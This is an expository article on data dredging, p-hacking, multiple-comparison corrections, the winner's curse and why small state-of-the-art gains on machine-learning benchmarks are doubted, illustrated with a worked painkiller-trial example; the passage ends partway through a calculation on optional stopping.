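# Data dredging, p-hacking and marginally significant results, and why small state-of-the-art gains are doubted

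## P-values, statistical power and benchmark scores

Data dredging means searching data for any pattern that passes a test of statistical significance, then reporting that pattern as if the researcher had tested nothing else. P-hacking is the related practice of choosing data, measures or analyses according to whether they make a result significant. Both add chance findings to the scientific literature, often ones that pass the test only narrowly, and statisticians have warned about them for decades. Similar doubts apply to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. Researchers there usually get a new method published by showing that it scores higher than earlier ones on a shared test, called a benchmark, and the lead can be very small.

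### A two-group experiment

Suppose a hospital randomly divides 100 patients into two groups of 50 and gives one group a new painkiller and the other a placebo. Each patient then rates their relief on a 100-point scale. Within each group, the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, which means roughly that a typical rating is 10 points from the group's average. The drug group's average is 3 points higher than the placebo group's.

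Those 3 points are an estimate of the **effect size**, the average difference the drug would make across an unlimited number of such patients. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. Here that gives 3/10, or 0.3.

Repeating the trial with 100 new patients would produce a somewhat different figure. The **standard error** measures how far the estimate would typically move from one repetition to the next. For this difference between two averages, it is √(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 points. Larger groups make it smaller, but the hospital would need four times as many patients to halve it.

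The **null hypothesis** is usually that the effect is zero, in this case that the drug works no better than the placebo. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The observed difference is 1.5 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, in about 13% of trials, so p = 0.13.

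Researchers call a result significant when its p-value falls below a **significance threshold**, written α and usually set at 0.05. In the painkiller trial, reaching that threshold would take a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 3.92 points. The threshold and the p-value are easy to confuse. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that researchers are supposed to fix α before the study, as part of its design, while the p-value is calculated from the data. The choice of 0.05 persists in large part out of habit. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) recall the statistician George Cobb's observation that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and that they use it because they were taught it in college.

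A significant result where there is no real effect is a **false positive**. If the null hypothesis is true and the researcher runs one test exactly as planned, the risk of a false positive equals α.

A **confidence interval** gives the range of effect sizes that a test at the chosen threshold would not reject. The 95% interval for the painkiller extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.9 to 6.9 points. It includes zero, which is equivalent to p > 0.05, but also effects twice as large as the one the hospital saw. The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true effect over many valid studies; any single interval either contains it or does not.

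**Power** is the probability that a study finds a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. If the painkiller truly adds 3 points, a trial with 50 patients per group has a power of only 32%, so about two in three such trials will miss the effect. With 200 per group, the standard error falls to 1 point and the power rises to 85%. Even studies with good power can often seem to contradict each other. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will be significant only 64% of the time, and only one will be significant 32% of the time.

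### How p-values spread out

If thousands of hospitals tested a drug that does nothing, their p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A trial's p-value is the share of no-effect trials that would come out at least as extreme, so the most extreme 1% of trials have p-values of 0.01 or less, and the most extreme 5% have p-values of 0.05 or less. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 therefore turns up 1% of the time, as often as one between 0 and 0.01 or between 0.70 and 0.71. In *P-Curve*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons judge sets of published results against this flat distribution.

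The formal proof takes one line. Let T be the test statistic (here, the difference divided by its standard error) and let F(t) be the probability under the null hypothesis that T is at most t. Then, for any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(T) ≤ u) = P(T ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that it falls at or below any value u in that range with probability u. The proof in the appendix to *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) requires a null hypothesis that specifies one exact value and a measurement on a continuous scale. Approximate tests can produce p-values that are not uniform. This happened with a normal approximation in simulations in *General Behaviour of P-Values Under the Null and Alternative* (2020), so the true false positive rate no longer matched α.

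When the effect is real, p-values cluster near 0. The trials' results centre on the true effect instead of on zero, so differences that would be rare without an effect become common. In an extreme example from Simonsohn and colleagues, a researcher who compares the heights of men and women in a sample of 100,000 is far more likely to get a p-value below 0.01 than one between 0.04 and 0.05. With smaller effects and smaller samples, p-values still cluster near 0, but less strongly. The figures for the painkiller are as follows.

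| P-value | No effect | True effect of 3 points, 50 per group (power 32%) | True effect of 3 points, 200 per group (power 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 1% | 14.1% | 66.4% |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 3% | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Above 0.05 | 95% | 67.7% | 14.9% |

As power increases, the share of very small p-values rises steeply, while the share between 0.04 and 0.05 changes little by comparison. This is one reason statisticians regard a lone result in that range as weak evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues report the same pattern for studies with 20 people per group. They expect about six p-values below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05 at 46% power, and about eighteen at 79% power.

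### What a p-value does not measure

The painkiller's p-value of 0.13 was calculated by assuming that the drug is useless, so it does not mean that the drug has a 13% chance of being useless. A threshold of 0.05 also does not mean that 5% of significant findings are false. Greenland and colleagues point out that if the null hypothesis is true, anyone who rejects it is certainly wrong. The proportion of significant findings that are false depends on how many of the tested effects are real and on the power of the studies, neither of which a p-value measures.

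A p-value does not measure the size of an effect either. The hospital that saw a 3-point difference with 50 patients per group got p = 0.13, but the same difference with 200 per group would have given p = 0.003. With enough data, even a trivial effect becomes significant. Effects of different sizes can also have the same p-value. A difference of 3 with a standard error of 1 and a difference of 12 with a standard error of 4 both give p = 0.003.

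A p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation. The assumption that matters most for data dredging, which Greenland and colleagues include in their list, is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A p-value of 0.03 has its textbook meaning if the hospital planned one comparison and reported it. If the staff looked at several measures of pain and reported the one with the smallest p-value, the arithmetic is the same, but the reported p-values are no longer evenly spread when the drug does nothing, and "p = 0.03" will appear more often than it should. Wasserstein and Lazar describe selectively reported p-values as "essentially uninterpretable".

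Some statisticians think science should abandon the 0.05 threshold, and a 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* recommended doing so. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* replied that p-values and significance tests remain important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers who see confidence intervals make fewer mistakes than readers who see only tests, though many still overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

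### Benchmarks and test sets

Machine learning researchers use benchmarks to judge whether a method works. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks the competing systems. In their example, MNIST, a program must name the handwritten digit in each small grey image. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of digits it gets right. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so any further gain on MNIST has to be tiny. Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, are built the same way. GSM8K, a well-known one, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and a model scores a point when its final answer is correct.

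The arrangement dates from the late 1980s. The US defence research agency DARPA had spent years funding artificial intelligence research that made ambitious promises, and it had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. It began to publish data for well-defined problems and to score competitors' results on examples they had not seen.

That separation of examples is the core of the method. Researchers fit a model to the **training set** by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its answers improve. They also have to choose the **hyperparameters**, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network. To do this, they compare versions of the model on a second group of examples, the **validation set**. They use the **test set** only to score the finished model. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarizes the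 method as letting researchers do whatever they like with the training data, provided that the ranking comes from the test data.

Chance affects benchmark scores in several ways. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the **seed** fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score. Language models also generate text partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing benchmark scores, notes that one model's results on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

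To show that a method is good, its inventors compare its benchmark score with that of an existing method, called the **baseline**. The most demanding baseline is the **state of the art** (SOTA), the method with the best score reported so far on that benchmark.

Researchers generally use a benchmark score to estimate how well a model would do beyond the questions in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, the average error on the test examples, from the expected error, the average over the whole population those examples came from. The first is an estimate of the second, just as results from 50 patients provide an estimate for all patients. The estimate is sound if there are enough test examples and they are independent of the model and drawn independently from a single population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language-model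 test as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, so the usual standard errors and confidence intervals apply. For instance, a score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

Benchmark questions are seldom sampled at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions. Many used material that was readily available, such as existing exams. The standard error accounts for chance variation in random sampling but cannot correct for bias in how questions were selected.

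A researcher may also care only about the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, released by the US standards agency in February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", the performance on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", the performance on the wider population of similar ones. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Considering only the listed questions removes the uncertainty that comes from choosing them, but other sources of chance remain, and a claim that one method is better than another nearly always extends beyond one list of questions. Most papers do not address the uncertainty in either sense. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and Miller observes that the industry customarily prints the highest score in bold without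 necessarily testing whether the lead is significant.

### Two rules for publication

Comparing two models is much like running the painkiller trial. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, likens the new method to the drug, the baseline to the standard treatment, and the test examples to the patients. A patient can usually take only one of the two drugs, but both models can answer every question, so researchers can remove much of the noise by comparing them question by question.

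Each field also has a rule for which results get published. In the experimental sciences the rule is, roughly, "publish if p is below 0.05". Lakens (2015), in *On the challenges of drawing conclusions from p-values just below 0.05*, attributes publication bias both to authors, who are more likely to submit significant results, and to editors and reviewers, who are more likely to welcome them. In machine learning the rule is closer to "publish if the score beats the record", which Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing Hardt's phrase, call the field's "iron rule". Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call benchmark performance the field's dominant selection rule, though the history they give includes an exception. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted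 that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

The significance threshold and the benchmark record both let through any result that passes them, whether through skill or luck. A threshold of 0.05 has a stated error rate, at least for a researcher who runs a single planned test, but a record has none. If a new method is exactly as good as the old one, and each gets one fair run on the same test, the new one will come out ahead about half the time. In principle, then, the benchmark rule is a much weaker safeguard. Whether it also rewards people who try many things and report the luckiest result, as the significance threshold does, depends on how researchers in each field search for their results and how soon lucky results are tested on new data.

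## Multiple comparisons and the selection of the best result

Data dredging produces significant results because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Suppose the hospital runs 20 separate trials of 20 painkillers, none of which does anything. Each trial has a probability of 1 − α of correctly coming out non-significant. If m such trials are independent, the probability that they all do so is (1 − α)^m, and the probability of at least one false positive is

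1 − (1 − α)^m.

In m independent tests at significance level α, the chance of at least one false positive when no real effects exist is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At α = 0.05 this is 10% for two tests, 34% for eight, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. The average number of false positives is mα, which is one for 20 tests and five for 100. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes a study with 90 comparisons between male and female animals, of which five were significant, compared with the 4.5 expected by chance alone.

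Tests within one study are usually correlated. If the hospital compared all 20 drugs with a single placebo group, and those patients happened to report little relief, every drug would look good at once. With groups of equal size, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and the probability of at least one false positive drops from 64% to about 42%. The average number of false positives is still one, because each of the 20 tests still has a 5% chance of producing one. Fewer searches produce any false positives, but those that do produce 2.4 on average instead of 1.6. If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, and the probability of at least one false positive would be 5%.

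### Correcting for the number of tests

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, which is a set of tests considered together. The simplest way to limit it is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result is significant only if p ≤ 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

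*Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives a short proof that the Bonferroni correction works. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of them produces a false positive with probability α/m, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most m₀ × α/m, which cannot exceed α. The proof holds for any correlation between the tests, though some descriptions of the method wrongly say that it assumes independence. The correction reduces power. The painkiller trial with 200 patients per group has 85% power at a threshold of 0.05 but only 60% at 0.00625.

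Sture Holm published a method in 1979 that recovers some of this power. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with a limit of α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The family-wise error rate is still at most α. The first false positive, if there is one, must be for the true null hypothesis with the smallest p-value. At that step all m₀ true null hypotheses are still in the list, so the limit is at most α/m₀, and the probability that any of their m₀ p-values is that small is at most α. Holm's method keeps every result that Bonferroni keeps and sometimes more.

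In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient target, the **false discovery rate**. This is the average proportion of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. In their procedure, the researcher again sorts the p-values and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m. Every result up to that rank is declared significant, including any whose p-value is above the limit for its own rank.

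Suppose one painkiller trial measures eight outcomes and gets the p-values below.

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | all three |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
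| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 | none |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 | none |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 | none |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | none |

Five outcomes are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. The p-value of 0.019 is slightly above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but it still counts as significant because the next p-value, 0.024, is below its limit.

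A short calculation shows the reasoning behind the Benjamini–Hochberg limits. If the drug affected none of the eight outcomes, the trial would produce 8 × 0.024 = 0.192 p-values of 0.024 or less on average. It produced four, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.192/4, or 4.8%. Adding the fifth outcome would raise the estimate to 8 × 0.041/5, or 6.6%, which is over the 5% limit.

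A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many families of tests, so a particular list of significant results may contain a higher share of false positives or none. When no effect is real, every significant result is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The procedure allows more false positives than family-wise control when many effects are real, but it also detects more of those effects. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later published a stricter version that holds for any correlation.

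The choice of correction method matters less when effects are strong. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) analysed test scores from a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and at five with Bonferroni.

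### Why the best result looks better than it is

A search also exaggerates the size of the winning result, whether or not anyone calculates a p-value. Take m independent estimates of effects that are all really zero, and measure each in standard errors, so that it follows a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one estimate is at most x, and φ(x) the corresponding density. The largest estimate is at most x only if all m of them are, which has probability Φ(x)^m. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest estimate, and its average is

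E(max) = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx.

For two estimates, the integral is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56 standard errors. Numerical integration gives about 1.4 standard errors for eight estimates, 1.9 for 20, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

In the painkiller trials with 50 patients per group, the standard error is 2 points. The best of 20 useless drugs will beat its placebo by 3.7 points on average, just short of the 3.92 needed for significance. The best of 100 will beat its placebo by 5 points on average. The same arithmetic applies to the best of several versions of a machine-learning model.

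The exaggeration grows slowly after the first few attempts. For any positive number t, the average of e^(t·max) is at most the sum of the averages for the separate estimates, which is m·e^(t²/2). Because e^(t·E(max)) is no larger than the average of e^(t·max), taking logarithms gives E(max) ≤ ln(m)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln m), so

E(max) ≤ √(2 ln m).

This bound holds however the estimates are correlated. Positive correlation usually makes the exaggeration smaller. For example, if the 20 drugs share one placebo group, the best one's average lead falls from 3.7 points to 2.6.

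Each estimate is the true effect plus a chance error, so picking the highest estimate favours drugs with large positive errors. If the hospital tests the winner on new patients, the true effect is the same but the new error averages zero. The estimate for the top-scoring of the 20 useless drugs therefore drops from 3.7 points to zero, on average. Statisticians call the original overestimate the **winner's curse**.

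Winners also shrink when the drugs really differ, but only part of the way. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each estimate has standard error s. The average true effect of drugs with a given estimate is

μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − μ).

If the 20 drugs add 3 points on average, and the standard deviation of their true effects (τ) and the standard error of each estimate (s) are both 2 points, the best estimate will be about 8.3 points and that drug's true effect about 5.6. A second trial would show about a third less benefit than the first, but the hospital would still have picked a better drug than average.

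Gelman and colleagues build this shrinkage into the analysis with a multilevel model, which pulls each site's estimate towards the overall average and pulls the most uncertain estimates furthest. They argue that this usually removes the need for a separate correction, and that effects are almost never exactly zero anyway. The model assumes that the effects come from a common distribution, which is reasonable for eight sites running one programme but harder to defend for unrelated questions.

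### Stricter thresholds in genetics and particle physics

A genome-wide association study tests single-letter DNA variants for links to a disease or trait. A million tests at p < 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives if no variant were linked to the trait. Geneticists therefore usually require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas with proposing this threshold.

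The million is an estimate of how many independent tests would be equivalent to testing every common variant in the genome. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of those variants are correlated. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* cites an estimate by the International HapMap Consortium that, for people of European descent, testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has roughly 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes about 900,000 independent tests.

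Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, reached a similar figure using permutation. They shuffled real data to break any link between genes and disease, then looked at how small the smallest p-value became by chance. They estimated that a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ would keep the family-wise error rate at 5% for the white British population. Studies that include many rare variants need a stricter threshold. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER* used 7.17 × 10⁻⁹, after simulating 1,000 traits with no genetic cause and recording the smallest p-value for each.

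Geneticists also learned from experience to accept such demanding thresholds. Pawitan and Sjölander recall that from the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tested genes they already suspected, and other teams could replicate few of the findings.

Particle physicists state significance in standard deviations of a normal distribution (σ) and by convention require 5σ for a discovery, a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace this convention to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. New particles appeared as bumps in graphs, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would generate more than a hundred 3σ bumps and about three 4σ bumps every year, but a 5σ bump only once in 35 years.

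Physicists of the time also had direct evidence that they could not recognize a real bump by eye. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated with no particle present. The first experimenter to use it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

Physicists call this problem the **look-elsewhere effect**, and they can now calculate its size for a single search. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a bump at least as large at the mass where it appeared, and the global p-value is the probability that chance would produce one anywhere in the range searched. Physicists can estimate the global value by running the whole search on simulated data without the particle. When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson, the signal's local significance was 5.9σ and its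 global significance was 5.1σ, a hundredfold difference in the p-value. Weaker signals often disappear. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a bump near 750 GeV that ATLAS and another experiment, CMS, saw at 3.9σ and 3.4σ, and that vanished when they collected more data.

The 5σ rule guards against underestimated uncertainty as well as multiple testing. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, notes that if physicists have underestimated the uncertainty of their equipment and methods by half, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ. Lyons considers one threshold for every search too blunt, and suggests 3σ for a process that established theory already predicts, 7σ for supersymmetric particles and over 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

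### The dispute over families of tests

Every correction depends on which tests a researcher counts. Geneticists usually count the variants but not the traits. *Rare copy-number variants as modulators of common disease susceptibility* sets a threshold of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for each trait. The threshold falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ if the correction covers all 61 traits in the study. According to Grosso and colleagues, nobody in particle physics formally corrects for all the searches at a laboratory.

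Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate the difficulty with a trial of a cancer drug that compared patients on ten characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a measure of how well patients function in daily life. This result is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, but it would have needed no correction if the researchers had declared that measure their main interest beforehand. Another team that received only the data on that measure could also call the result significant.

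The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Correction reduces false positives but makes researchers miss more real effects. Rothman argued that it also treats chance as the default explanation for everything observed, whereas science presumes that nature follows regular laws. He added that scientists should not penalize themselves for exploring leads that may prove wrong. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), he wrote that correction would make sense if scientists studied random numbers, but that researchers studying the physiological effects of drugs should expect real associations.

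Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends partly on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose a study runs 100 tests, each with 80% power to detect a real effect. If 90 effects are real, a Bonferroni correction cuts the average number of false positives from 0.5 to almost zero, but it also cuts the number of real effects found from 72 to about 22. That is worthwhile only if false positives are extremely harmful. If only ten effects are real, the uncorrected tests find eight of them along with an average of 4.5 false positives, so more than a third of the significant results are wrong.

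Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that false positives accumulate even when most effects are real, since two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the family-wise error rate. Frane also rejects the claim in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* that the correction concerns only the hypothesis that every effect is zero. The proof above supports Frane here, because it covers cases where only some null hypotheses are true. Frane recommends larger samples to reduce missed effects, which is sound advice for a planned drug trial but of little use to an epidemiologist whose data already exist.

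In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) objects to correcting for multiple tests when a separate conclusion is drawn from each. A researcher who tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and draws a conclusion about each subject, has a 5% risk of a false positive for each true null hypothesis, however many other tests there are. In Rubin's view, only the claim that there is a difference in at least one subject needs correction. The 5% figure is right for hypotheses named in advance, but if a hospital tests 20 useless drugs and announces whichever has the smallest p-value, that result will be a false positive 64% of the time.

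*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) recommends correction if, and only if, authors emphasize some results because their p-values are small. The family of tests to correct for is the set from which the authors selected those results. In one example, researchers test whether seven vitamins are related to mortality. A paper titled "Vitamin D and vitamin B12 are independent risk factors" needs a correction for seven tests, but a paper that reports that two out of seven vitamins are risk factors does not need one.

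They also describe a company that tests three doses of a drug, finds a significant effect only for the third, and markets that dose. Under Rubin's rule, the company could avoid correction by claiming to have tested three separate hypotheses, but their rule would require correction because the company chose the third dose for its significant result. Their rule handles selection better than Rubin's, but they acknowledge that emphasis is a matter of judgement and that researchers can convince themselves they always meant to focus on the best result.

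Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs*, reject both never correcting for multiple comparisons and always correcting for them. They think the Bonferroni correction is suitable only when real effects are very rare and false positives do far more harm than missed effects. Large genetic searches come close to meeting these conditions, unlike most other studies.

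Researchers correct for multiple comparisons inconsistently, even in medicine, where US regulators tell companies to always consider correction in drug trials. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that only 85 of 300 trials (28%) corrected for all their primary analyses. Correction also requires a known number of tests. Frane points out that if researchers planned no specific tests, it may be impossible to determine how many they could have chosen from, and that correcting only for the tests they formally ran gives a false sense of security.

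## P-hacking and the false-positive rate

Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define p-hacking as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. They limit the term to work on a single dataset and do not assume that the researcher means to deceive. A researcher who p-hacks usually reports only the analyses that gave a significant result, so readers cannot tell how many tests to correct for.

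### Practices that resemble p-hacking

Data dredging is broader than p-hacking. A p-hacker usually starts with a hypothesis, for example that a painkiller works, and looks for an analysis that supports it. Someone who dredges data may have no hypothesis and will accept any significant pattern. A hospital that measures 20 outcomes hoping that its drug does some good falls in between, because almost any significant result would support such a vague hypothesis.

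**HARKing**, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came first. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term in 1998. P-hacking keeps the hypothesis and changes the analysis, whereas HARKing changes the hypothesis to fit the results. Stefan and Schönbrodt note that tests on subgroups can be either. Suppose the painkiller has no significant effect overall but has one in women. A hospital that reports the result for women as evidence that the drug works is p-hacking. If its paper claims that the researchers had always expected the drug to work only in women, they are HARKing.

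Publication bias concerns whole studies and can occur even when no researcher p-hacks. It is hard to distinguish from p-hacking when a researcher tests a few patients, finds nothing, decides that they were only a pilot study and starts again. Leaving those patients out is p-hacking if they really belonged to the main experiment and publication bias if they were a separate study, and perhaps only the researcher can tell which.

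Fraud means inventing or altering data, while a p-hacker reports real analyses of real data. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel confessed to decades of fabrication, but the committees that investigated him also found bad practice in studies he had not fabricated. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, quote one example from the committees' report. An article described a six-item questionnaire, but the dataset contained only four of the items. In another experiment with the same questionnaire, two different items were missing, and the article mentioned neither omission. The committees saw no explanation except a wish to confirm the hypothesis. The answers were genuine, so this was not fabrication, but it would have misled readers about what the researchers measured.

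### The 2011 simulations

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulated experiments to measure how much p-hacking raises the false-positive rate. They studied "researcher degrees of freedom", the many choices a researcher can make when collecting and analysing data. Their basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people whose scores came from the same normal distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the researcher's analyses was significant.

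| Choice | What the simulated researcher tries | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Two measures with a correlation of 0.5, and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Sample size | 20 people per group, then 10 more per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender | No adjustment, an adjustment for gender, and a test of whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
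| Groups | Each pair from three groups, and a trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcome and sample size | Combinations of the above | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | Combinations of the above | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | Combinations of the above | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single choice raises the false-positive rate above 12.6%, but all four together raise it to 60.7%. If each choice added its own independent risk, the combined rate would be 36%. The simulated rate is higher because the choices can be combined into 72 possible analyses, from three versions of the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons between groups. If those analyses were independent, at least one would be significant 97.5% of the time, but the simulated rate is lower because they use much of the same data.

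Real researchers have many more choices. Simmons and colleagues looked at how about 30 articles in one psychology journal handled unusually fast or slow reaction times. Some excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, and others excluded those faster than 300. The limit for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these limits is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could defend whichever one gave a significant result.

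Stefan and Schönbrodt later simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking. A researcher who could choose among ten uncorrelated outcomes got a false positive roughly 40% of the time, and one who tried 12 methods of removing outliers got one almost 30% of the time. Larger samples did not lower either rate, because each extra test is as likely to produce a false positive in a large study as in a small one.

### A song that makes people younger

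Simmons and colleagues also ran two real experiments to show that p-hacking could support absurd conclusions. In one, 30 students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to a children's song, "Hot Potato", or an instrumental piece, "Kalimba". Those who heard the children's song said they felt older (p = 0.033).

The other experiment tested whether listening to a song could make people younger, which is impossible. According to the first version of the report, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the average age was 20.1 years among students who heard the Beatles song and 21.5 among the others (p = 0.040).

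Every statement in that report was true, but it left out much of the experiment:

- The experiment had 34 participants, not 20. There was a third group, which listened to "Hot Potato", and the authors dropped it from the analysis.
- The authors analysed the data after every session of about ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop.
- They also asked how old the students felt, how old their mothers were, what their politics were, how often they spoke of "the good old days", and several other questions. They could have used many of the answers as outcomes or adjustments.
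- Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and was not significant (p = 0.33).
- The outcome from the "Hot Potato" experiment, how old people felt, did not support the claim either. Students who heard the Beatles felt slightly older, though not significantly so (p = 0.168).

An adjustment for father's age sounds reasonable, since older students tend to have older fathers. A reviewer who saw only the short report could not have known that the result depended on the adjustment.

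"False-Positive Psychology" proposed disclosure as the remedy. It asked journals to require researchers to decide when to stop collecting data before they start, list every measure and experimental group, and show how the results change without any exclusions or adjustments. It also called for at least 20 people per group and urged reviewers to tolerate imperfect results. The paper argued that there was no way to correct for choices nobody can count, and that Bayesian statistics would only give researchers more choices.

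### Optional stopping

Researchers who practise **optional stopping** test their data repeatedly during collection and stop collecting as soon as a result is significant. Simmons et al. found that many of their colleagues thought this did almost no harm. More data usually improve a study, so adding participants can look like extra care.

Suppose a hospital tests a useless painkiller on 25 patients per group. If p < 0.05, it stops and announces a success. Otherwise it recruits another 25 per group and tests all 50 per group. The first test produces a false positive 5% of the time, and the other 95% of trials get a second chance to produce one.

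Let Z₁ be the difference at the first test, measured in standard errors, and let B be the difference among the new patients alone, measured in the same way. The second test combines the two halves, so its result is Z₂ = (Z₁ + B)/√2. The total false-positive rate is

P(|Z₁| ≥ 1.96) + P(|Z₁| < 1.96 and |Z₂| ≥ 1.96) = 0.050 + 0.033 = 0.083.

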